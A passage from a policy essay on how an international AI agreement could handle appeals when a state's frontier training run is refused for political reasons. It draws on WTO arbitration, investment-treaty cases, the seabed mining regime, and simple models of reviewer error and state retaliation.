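The MPIA has produced few awards. The first came in December 2022, when arbitrators took 76 days to decide a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries. Colombia had raised only four points, and the arbitrators limited the length of written arguments. The second came in 2025, according to the law firm Aceris Law. The EU and Türkiye, which has not joined the MPIA, used similar rules for a dispute over medicines in 2022.

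The prospect of arbitration may do more to resolve disputes than the awards themselves. By March 2025, METI had counted 13 cases in which the parties agreed to this kind of appeal, and nine of those ended without an appeal. China accepted a ruling against its duties on Japanese stainless steel and dropped them in July 2024, but kept similar duties on steel from the EU, Indonesia and South Korea. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* describes two other disputes, over European steel and Costa Rican avocados, in which the parties had agreed to arbitrate but did not appeal. METI's conclusion that the agreements help to resolve disputes is plausible, but governments that sign up are probably also more willing to comply.

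The MPIA does not solve the original problem, because joining is voluntary. The EU complained in *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (EEAS, 2026) that it had repeatedly offered Indonesia arbitration, but Indonesia appealed to the non-functioning Appellate Body instead. Pelc's *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?* describes the MPIA as a voluntary workaround for the American blockade. A workaround that leaves out the obstructing state would be of little use to an AI body, since State B could stay outside and keep blocking appeals.

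The MPIA would probably not satisfy the United States either, because the United States objects to treating the Appellate Body's earlier rulings as precedents. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* finds that arbitrators in both 2022 cases started from those rulings. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years.

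### Appointments that no state can block

WTO panels have kept working partly because the Director-General can fill their seats when governments disagree. An AI agreement should likewise ensure that all seats on its appeal body are filled automatically if governments can't agree.

Each member state could nominate two people to a pool for a single term. If members had not agreed on a new judge by the day a seat became vacant, the agency would draw one by lot from the pool. For each case, it would choose three judges and two reserves the same way it chooses reviewers. Drawing lots is safer than letting the head of the agency choose, because states can also block the head's appointment. The United States delayed the appointment of the WTO's current Director-General for about three months in 2020 and 2021.

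The agreement should also let departing judges finish their cases. The WTO's Appellate Body allowed this under a rule it wrote itself, and the United States complained that WTO members had never approved it. States should fund the judges several years in advance, since a large contributor could otherwise stop the appeals by withholding money.

A serious argument against making appointments automatic is that some governments may refuse to join an AI body without a tool like the one the United States had at the WTO. Blocking appointments was its strongest tool against a court that it thought was exceeding its powers. An AI body could instead let three-quarters of its members correct a legal interpretation for future cases. A milder proposal from WTO reform talks would have members discuss judges' interpretations. The United States might accept neither, because it was often alone in its objections.

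An AI body could also do without a second appeal. A WTO panel is the first set of judges to hear a case, but an AI panel would hear State A's appeal after reviewers had already assessed its application. WTO members are considering a similar change, and in October 2026 they discussed making panel reports final.

### What a successful appeal should achieve

If a state wins its appeal against a refusal, the simplest remedy is to order the reviewers to decide again. This leaves the technical decision with technical reviewers, but they could refuse the training run a second time for a different reason. New reviewers should therefore take the case and consider only the point on which the first refusal failed, unless new evidence emerges. Without such a limit, the process could drag on, as it can at the WTO, where governments can start new proceedings about compliance as often as they like.

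Alternatively, the judges could approve the run themselves. This would stop obstruction fastest, but a training run could then start without any technical reviewer having accepted it. The judges should have this power only if the second refusal is also faulty or the reviewers never gave proper reasons. Even then, they should approve the run only if they find, with help from their own technical staff, that it meets the published criteria, and they should impose the usual monitoring.

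Retaliation is the WTO's last resort because nobody can force a government to repeal a tariff or lift a ban. Retaliation often fails. In 1999, the WTO authorised American retaliation worth $116.8 million a year over Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, but Europe kept the ban. Japan won a case over US duties on hot-rolled steel in August 2001, and the United States was still reporting to members on its compliance in November 2026. Brazil won the right to retaliate across sectors in a dispute over American cotton but never used it.

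Retaliation would work even worse for training runs. State A could delay one of State B's runs, but this would stop a second run, possibly also a safe one, without getting State A's own run started. It would also punish State B for a decision by an international panel, so State A would first have to prove that State B had influenced the reviewers. Retaliation makes more sense where one state's inspector refused the run and that state ignores the ruling. Even then, the agreement should never allow State A to retaliate by letting its developer train without approval, because that would defeat the agreement's purpose.

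State A might still do that if it had no working appeal. The EU and Brazil have passed laws that let them retaliate when another government appeals to a body that cannot hear the case. Brazil has to wait only 60 days after giving notice.

None of these remedies pays the developer for the time it has lost, which would require a separate claim for damages.

### A six-week timetable

METI lists 18 complaints by Japan that ended in an adopted ruling. They took between 19 and 47 months from the request for consultations to adoption, with a median of about 25. The fastest concerned an American anti-dumping law from 1916. The slowest, which Japan lost, concerned Korean restrictions on Japanese seafood. Winning governments then had to wait for compliance. China dropped its duties on Japanese steel about three years after Japan complained.

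Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the lead on its capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, lasted a median of about seven weeks. Japan's median case lasted roughly sixteen times as long. A developer can lose the lead and regain it, so a refused training run does not become worthless after seven weeks. But after two years, State A's developer would probably have no use for permission to train the model it had planned.

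An AI body could aim for this timetable:

| Day after the refusal | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 | State A files a short appeal listing the reviewers' errors, and the agency hands over the file |
| 5 | The agency draws the judges by lot |
| 12 | The agency replies, and other states, including State B, may comment |
| 16 | The judges hold a one-day hearing |
| 21 | The judges rule |
| 35 | If State A has won, new reviewers decide again |
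| 42 | If they refuse, the judges review that decision and may approve the run |

Twenty-one days is ambitious, since the arbitrators in the Colombian case took 76 days to decide four points of law. But the AI judges would study only one application, and the reviewers would already have prepared a complete file on it. The judges would also have less to do if they checked the reviewers' forecasts without making their own. If they missed a deadline, the reserves could take over.

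The run has to stay blocked during the appeal. Otherwise, State A could start a dangerous run just by filing a short document on day 3. If all 20 developers in the earlier example could train while they appealed, 15 dangerous runs would begin. A stop order on day 21 might come too late to prevent a theft. Challenged measures also normally stay in force during a WTO dispute, which is a much heavier burden when the dispute lasts two years.

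State B would still gain up to six weeks from a political denial, on top of the time the reviewers took. To reduce that gain, the agreement could let State A's developer keep preparing its data and running trial models too small to need approval. The developer could then start the full run the day it won its appeal.

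## Claims brought by the developer

State A's government might trade away its developer's appeal, or it might be glad that the run has stopped. If Chinese inspectors had blocked an Anthropic training run in March 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, the US government might not have fought very hard for the run.

International law normally lets a government choose whether to take up a company's claim. In Barcelona Traction (1970), a case about a Canadian power company that a Spanish court had declared bankrupt, the ICJ held that the state alone makes this choice and decides when to abandon the claim. It may do so for political reasons unrelated to the case.

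Investment treaties let the developer sue the host state directly. Once the developer has agreed to ICSID arbitration, its home government may not bring its own claim unless the host state ignores the award. The drawback is that nobody screens the claims. A government might accept a refusal because it thinks the reviewers were right about the danger, but a developer with idle chips has a reason to challenge almost any refusal.

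### Three refused permits

The Spanish company Tecmed ran a hazardous waste landfill near Hermosillo, in northern Mexico, under a permit it had to renew every year. In November 1998, the federal environmental agency refused to renew the permit and ordered the landfill to close. The agency cited several breaches, such as taking more waste than the permit allowed. According to IISD's *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2018), the company had also agreed to move the landfill farther from the city but had not yet done so.

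In ICSID's *Tecnicas Medioambientales Tecmed S.A. v. The United Mexican States* (2003), the tribunal largely agreed with Tecmed that it had lost its permit for political reasons. It considered the company's breaches too minor to justify closure and found that officials had mainly been responding to local protests. The protests had not caused an emergency serious enough to justify destroying the investment without compensation, although protests can be a legitimate reason to act. The agency had also never warned the company that it might lose its permit, so the company had no chance to correct the breaches. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, records a claim of $52 million and an award of $5.5 million.

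Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, had a contract to develop Las Cristinas, a gold deposit in Venezuela. In 2007, the environment ministry told the company it would get its permit once it posted a bond and paid environmental taxes. IISD's *Crystallex International Corporation v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2016) reports that Crystallex did both, but the ministry refused the permit in April 2008, citing the environment and the indigenous peoples of the Imataca reserve. In early 2009, President Hugo Chávez announced that the state had taken over the deposit, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Crystallex International Corporation v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2017).

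The tribunal accepted that Venezuela could refuse permits and that regulators deserve deference on technical questions. But the refusal letter gave thin reasons for rejecting a project that officials had studied for years. It mentioned global warming, for example, without supporting analysis. Crystallex quotes the tribunal's criticism of the ministry's "non-transparent and inconsistent conduct". The tribunal concluded that the refusal and the later cancellation of the contract were part of a political agenda to nationalise the mine without paying for it, and awarded $1.202 billion plus interest, according to IISD. Venezuelan officials had publicly announced their plans, which made the motive unusually easy to prove.

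Bilcon, a company owned by an American family, wanted to open a quarry and marine terminal in Nova Scotia. The federal and provincial governments sent the project to a joint review panel, which recommended rejecting it, mainly on the ground that the quarry conflicted with "community core values". Both governments followed the recommendation (Bankes, 2015).

In March 2015, two of the three arbitrators found that Canada had treated Bilcon unfairly, in part because the company had no notice that the panel would apply such a test. According to Doelle's *The Bilcon NAFTA Arbitration*, the majority also found that the panel had not completed the analysis, required by Canadian law, of whether significant harm was likely to remain after mitigation.

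The investors initially claimed $300 million, according to IISD's *UNCITRAL tribunal finds Canada's environmental assessment breached international minimum standard of treatment* (2015), and later raised the claim to at least $443 million. In 2019, the tribunal awarded $7 million. It compensated Bilcon only for losing the chance of a fair review, because the quarry might not have passed one.

| Case | What the tribunal found wrong | Claimed | Awarded, before interest |
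|---|---|---|---|
| Tecmed | Officials closed the site over protests, without warning the company | $52 million | $5.5 million |
| Crystallex | The ministry went back on its assurance and gave thin reasons | $3.16 billion | $1.202 billion |
| Bilcon | The panel used a criterion it had not told the company about | $443 million | $7 million |

### What fair treatment adds to equal treatment

All three companies relied on a promise of "fair and equitable treatment", which appears in most investment treaties. Most-favoured-nation treatment and national treatment require a comparison with someone the state treated better. Fair and equitable treatment is a minimum standard, so a state can breach it even if it treats every applicant equally badly.

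A minimum standard would help a developer that proposes the first training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, because it has no similar application to compare with its own. Suppose the international body tells the developer in May that it only needs better locks on its server rooms. The developer installs them, but in July the body refuses the run under a criterion it never published. The developer could complain about the broken assurance, as Crystallex did, and about the unpublished criterion, as Bilcon did, without knowing how the body treated anyone else.

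The same conduct can breach both duties. Chevry (2015) notes in *Bilcon et al. v. Canada* that the majority also found a breach of national treatment. To reach that finding, the arbitrators had to compare the quarry with other projects that Canada had reviewed under the usual test.

"Fair" is vague, and some tribunals have interpreted it as requiring a great deal of states. The Tecmed tribunal expected a state to act consistently, without ambiguity and "totally transparently". The lawyer Zachary Douglas objected that this describes perfect regulation in a perfect world. An AI body could not meet such a standard, because it would have to change its position whenever researchers discovered a new danger.

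The 2016 trade agreement between Canada and the European Union lists the main kinds of unfair treatment, including a fundamental breach of due process, manifest arbitrariness and targeted discrimination on wrongful grounds such as race or religion. A list like this would suit an AI agreement better, with the developer's nationality among the wrongful grounds.

### The case for deferring to the regulator

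Donald McRae, Canada's appointee to the Bilcon tribunal, disagreed with his colleagues on the central question. In *Dissenting Opinion of Professor Donald McRae*, he argued that "community core values" was another way of describing effects on people and the local economy, which the review panel had to consider anyway. If the panel had misapplied Canadian law, Bilcon could have gone to a Canadian court. He feared that future panels would give too little weight to a project's effects on people because a company might sue for damages.

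Dalhousie University's *Clayton Whites Point NAFTA Challenge Troubling* (2015) likewise argues that the majority misunderstood the expert evidence on Canadian environmental law. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Bilcon Decision* (2015) defends the majority, arguing that the province had encouraged Bilcon to invest and the panel then rejected the quarry for a reason outside the legal framework.

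McRae's point about local courts has little relevance to an international AI body, since ordinary courts would normally have no authority over it. His worry about outsiders misreading a specialised standard does apply. Judges can easily check whether the body had published a criterion, but they are less likely to know whether a forecast of a model's hacking ability falls under it.

Tribunals also side with regulators. Quebec revoked the American company Lone Pine's permit to explore for gas beneath the St Lawrence River, and in 2022 a tribunal found that Canada was not liable. Law360 lists a partial dissent among the documents in the case.

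### Why investment treaties would not cover most refusals

Investment treaties protect investors abroad, but State A's developer is operating at home. Even if it owns an office in State B, the refusal concerns a data centre in State A, so a tribunal would probably find the refusal too weakly connected to the office.

A developer that trains abroad might be able to sue the host country under an investment treaty. For example, if an American company has built a data centre in Norway, and Norway stops a training run there because the international body refused to approve it, Norway could owe the company damages for obeying the AI agreement. The agreement should therefore rule out such claims and send the disputes to its own appeal panel instead.

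The developer could rarely sue the international body in a national court either. Treaties usually give international organisations immunity from lawsuits. In Jam v. International Finance Corporation (2019), the US Supreme Court allowed lawsuits against some organisations over their commercial activities, but refusing to approve a training run is regulatory, not commercial. In 1999, the European Court of Human Rights said that an important factor in accepting immunity was whether the claimant had a reasonable alternative to court. Yet in 2013 it accepted the UN's immunity from a claim by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, although the relatives had no such alternative.

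Immunity is useful here because, without it, State B's courts could order the body to stop State A's training run while State A's courts ordered the body to allow it.

Suing State B would raise the question of attribution, or whose act the refusal legally was. In 2011, the UN's International Law Commission published non-binding articles on the responsibility of international organisations. Under these articles, the acts of an organisation's staff normally count as acts of the organisation. A member state isn't responsible just because it took part in a decision under the organisation's rules. It can be responsible if it directed and controlled a wrongful decision, but the developer would have to prove that.

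Whether a body's acts are attributable to the state can be disputed even within one country. After the Bilcon award, the Government of Canada (2015) argued in another arbitration that the Bilcon tribunal had been wrong to treat the review panel's acts as Canada's.

One way around the problem is to challenge a state's objection rather than the collective decision that followed. In 2008, NATO did not invite Macedonia to join after Greece objected over the country's name. Greece had promised in a 1995 agreement not to object on that ground if Macedonia applied under a provisional name. In 2011, the ICJ ruled that Greece had broken its promise. The court did not need to attribute NATO's decision to Greece, because the objection itself was the breach.

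An AI agreement could similarly forbid members from seeking a refusal on any ground outside the published criteria. State B's messages to reviewers could then be a breach even if its vote made no difference. But Greece stated its objection openly, whereas State B would probably be more careful. Attribution would be simpler under the MIRI draft, because each inspector acts for a single government.

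### How the seabed system approves contractors

The closest existing model is the system that governs deep seabed mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of humankind, and the International Seabed Authority controls exploration and mining there. A company needs sponsorship from a state that belongs to the convention, and an approved plan of work, which becomes a contract with the Authority.

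The company applies to the Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts who review the plan and advise the Authority's 36-member Council. If the experts recommend approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its four voting groups. If the Council doesn't decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

An AI body could borrow the voting rule for runs its technical reviewers had already approved. State B would then need a broad coalition to overturn an approval. This would be safer than approving runs that nobody had finished reviewing, but it would give State B more reason to influence the reviewers.

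### Articles 187 and 189

The Seabed Disputes Chamber, an eleven-judge chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), hears disputes about the system. Article 187 lets companies as well as states sue the Authority. A contractor can bring a claim about its contract or about acts that directly affect its legitimate interests. A company with a sponsoring state can also sue if the Authority refuses it a contract, which is very close to what State A's developer would need.

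Because a company cannot apply without a sponsoring state, that state keeps some influence. Under dual approval, State A has already approved the run, so the agreement could treat that approval as sponsorship for the whole appeal. State A's government would then be unable to end the case by withdrawing its support.

Under Article 189, the judges have no jurisdiction over the Authority's use of its discretionary powers and may "in no case" substitute their discretion for the Authority's. They also can't declare its rules invalid. They may decide whether applying a rule in a particular case broke the Authority's obligations, whether the Authority exceeded its jurisdiction or misused its power, and whether it owes damages or another remedy.

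This limit exists because the Authority has the technical staff and acts for all the convention's members, whereas the judges see one dispute at a time. But a rule like Article 189 would leave a serious gap for an AI body. If State B persuaded the body to adopt a criterion that only State A's developer would fail, the judges could not strike it down. The developer could allege misuse of power, but it would then usually have to show that the body had acted for an improper purpose, and so would again face the difficulty of proving motive.

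### The first cases in 2026

ITLOS began work in 1996, but for decades the Chamber issued only one advisory opinion, in 2011. It received its first two contentious cases in June 2026, from Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining, subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. Nauru (now officially Naoero) and Tonga sponsor the two companies.

According to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*, the dispute began when the parent company asked the United States, which has not joined the convention, for permission to mine in international waters. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision by mid-December.

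The Authority's Council ordered an inquiry into possible breaches of contract in July 2025. In March 2026, the Authority told NORI that it needed "specific attention to possible non-compliance" and asked, among other things, whether NORI had shared its exploration data outside the contract. The Authority had a legitimate reason to ask, given the parent company's plans. NORI wanted to know the inquiry's legal basis and procedure. The Commission's chair replied that she could not answer for the whole Commission while it was out of session, and the Authority did not offer to extend its deadline of 31 May until late June. Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority* reports that NORI had also applied to extend its contract, which would expire on 22 July, and complained that the Authority had treated other applicants differently.

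In ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Authority argued that Article 189 protected its decision to ask questions. The judges agreed that they could not review the merits of its discretionary decisions, but held that due process was a legal requirement outside that discretion. The Authority's own Council had demanded due process "at every stage" of the inquiry, which made the point hard to dispute.

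The judges issued their interim order on 18 July, 43 days after NORI filed its case. According to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), they required the Authority to follow due process in both procedures and to give NORI enough information to answer the questions. They did not suspend the inquiry (Hong, *Before Exploitation Begins*, 2026). EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) argues that the orders treat effective regulation and procedural fairness as parts of the same legal system. The orders are interim, and the International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* stresses that they leave the merits and jurisdiction open.

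The Council later extended NORI's contract by five years, as PINA reports. The court case may have helped, but it also nearly prevented the extension. In late June, the Chamber's president told both sides not to do anything that might undermine a later order. In response, the Authority suspended work on the extension, and resumed it only about two weeks before the contract would have expired. An AI agreement should say expressly that a lawsuit about one part of a review doesn't stop the rest.

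The case also shows that a company can complain before it receives a final decision. State A's developer could use the same right against a series of pointless information requests. To prevent constant litigation, the agreement could allow one such complaint per application and give the judges a week to decide it.

### Damages or a new review

The Authority told the Chamber that NORI could lose only revenue, which money could replace. NORI answered that it was defending its right to a fair procedure. The judges sided with NORI on this point. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), they found that financial compensation may not be adequate for a loss of due process. State A's developer would be in a similar position, because damages would not restore its lead over a competitor.

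A new review by different people is therefore the better main remedy. The developer could get one through the appeal panel and six-week timetable already proposed for states, if the agreement let it file its own appeal. Damages would then cover only the delay. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each and stood idle for those six weeks, the loss would be about $200 million. Lost profits could be far larger, but nobody can reliably estimate the profits of a model that doesn't exist.

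The main objection to damages is that they would discourage justified refusals. In the earlier example of 20 refused runs, the appeal panel would overturn six refusals on average, including 1.5 refusals of dangerous runs. If damages were $200 million per overturned refusal, the body would owe $1.2 billion, including $300 million for refusals that were correct. It could avoid all damages by approving every run, since the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

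There is some evidence that governments respond to this kind of pressure. New Zealand delayed its law on plain cigarette packets while Australia defended a similar law against the tobacco company Philip Morris. Australia kept its law and won the investment case, so the threat of damages doesn't always work. But an international body with a budget of $100 million might be more cautious than a rich country.

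Damages would also do little to deter State B. If it pays 20 per cent of the body's budget, it would pay $40 million of a $200 million award. If the delay were worth $200 million to its own developers, State B would still be $160 million ahead. State A would pay part of its own developer's award, and so would every member that had nothing to do with the refusal.

The agreement can reduce these problems by capping or excluding liability. One European merger case ended in a very low award. In 2001, the European Commission blocked Schneider Electric's merger with Legrand, partly because of an objection that it had not clearly put to the companies beforehand. A court annulled the decision, and Schneider claimed about €1.7 billion. In 2009, the EU's highest court accepted that the Commission's error was serious enough for liability but rejected most of the claim, because Schneider had chosen to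 sell Legrand when it did. Schneider eventually received €50,000 for the cost of taking part in the renewed review.

For training runs, the agreement could exclude damages for honest mistakes about risk and for lost profits. It could require the body to pay for idle chips, up to perhaps $20 million per refusal, when reviewers used a secret criterion or refused to give reasons. In the example above, even if all six overturned refusals involved such faults, the body would owe at most $120 million. If the developer proved that State B had secretly pressured the reviewers, State B should pay the full cost of the idle chips itself.

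## Effects on safety, and whether rival states would comply

Safeguards against political denial also make honest refusals harder. Strict recusal rules can exclude the people who best understand a training method, a deadline leaves less time to find a hidden flaw, and the prospect of paying damages could push the reviewing body towards approval. An agreement therefore has to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful approvals, which could do far more harm.

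### How many approvals a run should need

In this example, the panel again has five members, and each neutral reviewer errs with probability 0.1. Of every 100 proposed runs, 5 are dangerous. Refusing a safe run loses 1 unit of benefit, and approving a dangerous run causes a catastrophe with 1,000 units of harm.

| Approvals needed | Safe runs refused | Dangerous runs approved | Expected cost per 100 runs | Expected cost if one reviewer is hostile |
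|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 44 | 23 |
| 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 10 | 33 |
| 5 | 41.0% | 0.001% | 39 | 95 |

The first three columns of figures assume five neutral reviewers. If a run needs only three approvals, almost all of the expected loss comes from the rare dangerous run that is approved. Requiring a fourth approval blocks about seven more safe runs in every hundred proposals, but cuts the expected loss by more than three-quarters.

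The last column weakens the case for recusal. When a run needs three approvals, a hostile reviewer roughly halves the expected cost, because a reviewer who refuses everything also refuses the dangerous runs. Replacing State B's reviewer with a neutral one would help State A's developer but make everyone else less safe, unless the agreement also raised the number of approvals required. The best panel in the table has five neutral reviewers and requires four approvals.

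This result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Four approvals are better than three if a catastrophe would do more than about 170 units of harm, and unanimity is better than four above about 14,000. Someone who thinks a bad training run could kill everyone might reasonably want every reviewer to have a veto, provided all the reviewers are honest. Extra votes also help much less if the reviewers' errors are not independent.

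### How much proof of danger to demand

Suppose a run would be catastrophic with probability q. Let H be the harm from a catastrophe and B the benefit of a safe run. Approving the run has an expected value of (1 − q)B − qH, while refusing it has a value of zero. Refusal is therefore right when

q > B/(B + H).

If H is a thousand times B, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

The balance of probabilities (more likely than not) is a sensible standard for facts such as a reviewer's funding. If an appeal panel applied it to the danger itself, reviewers would have to show that the chance of catastrophe was above 50 per cent, which makes sense only if a catastrophe is no worse than a safe run is good. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a safe run does good. The panel would still overturn the refusal of a run with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, although the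 expected harm of approving it is about 20 times the expected benefit.

However, a threshold of 0.1 per cent is also very convenient for State B. Nobody can reliably distinguish a risk of 0.05 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent, so a hostile reviewer can nearly always claim that a run exceeds the threshold.

The appeal panel should ask whether the reviewers applied the same threshold to everyone. If they refused State A's training run at an estimated risk of 0.3 per cent after approving State C's at 0.4 per cent, the panel can send the case back without deciding whether either estimate is right. Published limits on things that reviewers can measure, such as how many test systems a model breaks into, make the comparison easier.

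The same arithmetic counts against full rehearings. In the earlier example of 20 refused runs, rehearings released 4.5 safe runs and 1.5 dangerous ones on average. If H is a thousand times B, these rehearings do more good than harm only if a dangerous run has less than about a 0.4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

A good objection to all these calculations is that they assume a refusal removes the danger. If there is a 90 per cent chance that another developer will train an equally dangerous model anyway, refusing State A's run prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, and the threshold rises to about 1 per cent. A refusal improves safety much less if State B ignores refusals of its own runs.

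### Why a rival might hold back

Suppose State B gains G once by blocking a safe run in State A. State A retaliates in every later round of applications, which costs State B an amount L each time. State B values each round at a fraction d of the round before it. This fraction, the discount factor, is lower if the government is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon. The later losses add up to dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which equals dL/(1 − d). Restraint pays only if

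dL/(1 − d) > G.

With G = 3 and L = 1, d must exceed 0.75 for State B to do better by complying. At d = 0.9, the later losses add up to 9, three times the gain. At d = 0.6, they add up to only 1.5, so State B does better by blocking the run.

State A also has to recognise a political denial before it can retaliate. If it recognises only half of them, the expected loss per round falls to 0.5 and d must exceed about 0.86. Written reasons and a register of decisions make political denials easier to recognise, so they discourage such denials even when nobody appeals. They also make State A less likely to retaliate against an honest refusal. Such retaliation would give reviewers a reason to approve dangerous runs.

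Retaliation matters little to a state with few large training runs to lose. If L is only 0.25, d must exceed 0.92. American chip policy may put China in this position. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Whatever their effect on American security, these restrictions could leave China with fewer large training runs, and so with less to lose if the United States blocked some of them.

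The argument for restraint fails if State B thinks one training run could decide the race. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance that State A's run would do so, and values preventing that outcome at 100. Its expected gain from blocking the run rises from 3 to 12.7, so it would hold back only if d exceeded about 0.93. But if every round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last that matters, d can't be higher than 0.9, so even a perfectly patient government would block the run. A government that expected to win outright would have even less reason to hold back, since a defeated rival could hardly retaliate.

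Political leaders do talk in these terms. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* quotes President Trump telling the General Assembly on 22 September that "whoever wins, superintelligence wins". He wants that word to replace "artificial intelligence", so he may not have meant machines smarter than humans. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, compares AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. If governments saw AI his way, they would expect many more rounds and have more reason to hold back. But a speech is weak evidence of what a government believes, and Gong doesn't speak for the Chinese government.

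The US–China trade truce is a current test of reciprocity. The two governments agreed to it in South Korea in October 2025, and it expires on 10 January 2027. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Washington accuses Beijing of failing to ease rare earth supplies to American companies as promised. China has nevertheless extended its suspension of some export restrictions until January. An expiry date weakens the incentive to comply as it approaches, unless both sides expect to renew the agreement. Trump and Xi Jinping are due to meet in Miami in mid-December.

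### Rulings that great powers obeyed and ignored

Trade scholars usually put compliance with adverse WTO rulings at roughly 80 to 90 per cent. That figure is less reassuring than it looks because it includes governments that complied years late and gives minor customs disputes the same weight as major ones.

The United States has often complied with WTO rulings when retaliation would have been expensive. President George W. Bush lifted his steel tariffs in December 2003, after the United States lost at the WTO and while the European Union was threatening duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods. In 2015, Congress repealed origin-labeling rules for beef and pork after arbitrators allowed Canada and Mexico to retaliate by about $1 billion a year. Antigua won the online gambling case but could retaliate by only $21 million a year, and more than a decade later the United States had still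 not complied.

China's trade record is mixed too. It dropped its export quotas on rare earths in 2015 after losing a WTO case. It lost another case in 2012 over its treatment of foreign payment card companies and declared in 2013 that it had complied, but American Express did not get its licence to process domestic card payments until 2020.

The United States and China have both openly defied rulings on security or territory. In the 1980s, Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ for supporting armed rebels and mining its harbours. The United States stopped taking part once the court accepted the case. After losing in 1986, it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China refused to take part in the Philippines' case over the South China Sea, and in 2016 it called the tribunal's award "null and void".

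A government may also be unable to enforce compliance at home. In 2004, the ICJ ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom officials had not told of their right to consular help. President Bush told state courts to obey, but the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that he could not force them to, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August.

Governments would probably treat a frontier training run more like a security matter than a steel tariff, so the WTO's compliance rate overstates how often they would comply. But a ruling in State A's favour may require very little of State B. At the WTO, the losing government has to change its own law or policy. If an international body issues the approval, State A's run can start without State B doing anything. Under the MIRI draft, a foreign inspector could defy a ruling by still refusing to sign, so an appeal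 ruling should be able to replace the missing signature.

State B could still stop paying its contributions or leave the agreement. State A has the harder duty when it loses, because it must stop its own developer from using chips that are ready to run.

### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States should not make any such agreement with China. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's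 poor record on arms control as precedents.

They also argue that China has more to gain from a general slowdown because it is behind in AI models and chips. They consider verification almost impossible, since the same model can draft a legal brief, write phishing emails and help design proteins with no change visible to an inspector. They want Washington to develop AI as fast as it can and to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and other inputs as broadly as possible. According to a footnote, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section that contains the verification argument, and the two authors edited it.

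Critics' strongest objection to dual approval concerns the slower competitor. A state that is behind gains more from blocking its rival's training runs and loses less when the rival retaliates, which is why a veto over individual runs is so dangerous. The objection is weaker against an agreement that removes the veto.

The record is more mixed than a contrast between a law-abiding United States and a cheating China suggests. Texas executed José Medellín despite an order from the International Court of Justice, and China gave up its rare-earth export quotas after losing a WTO case. Soviet compliance also varied with the quality of inspection. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ weapons programme under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, but destroyed 1,846 missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had them. Russia later broke the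 missile treaty too, but years after its inspections had ended.

Dodge and Hochberg's doubts about verification are also in some tension with their own plan. A regime for training runs would mainly track large clusters of chips, not what people do with a finished model. To deny China chips, Washington has to know where the chips are, and that information would help inspectors too. They admit that current export controls leak badly, citing fraud charges in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations that tried to get access to such chips through cloud services. Stricter controls might fix this, but an agreement could then benefit from the same tracking.

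The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* makes the opposite case. Its author, a defence and technology policy adviser, argues that rules without China would govern only Western developers, while people across Asia, Africa and Latin America already use Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. He compares AI with cyber security, where a UN expert group agreed eleven voluntary norms in 2015 and states reaffirmed them in 2021. He argues that the norms created a common language and habits of consultation even without enforcement. This precedent supports talks with China and mutual incident reporting, but it gives little reason to think either government would obey a ruling about its largest training run.

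Talks may also help a government that expects the other side to cheat. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials say that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably learns something about the United States too.

### What Washington and Beijing accept

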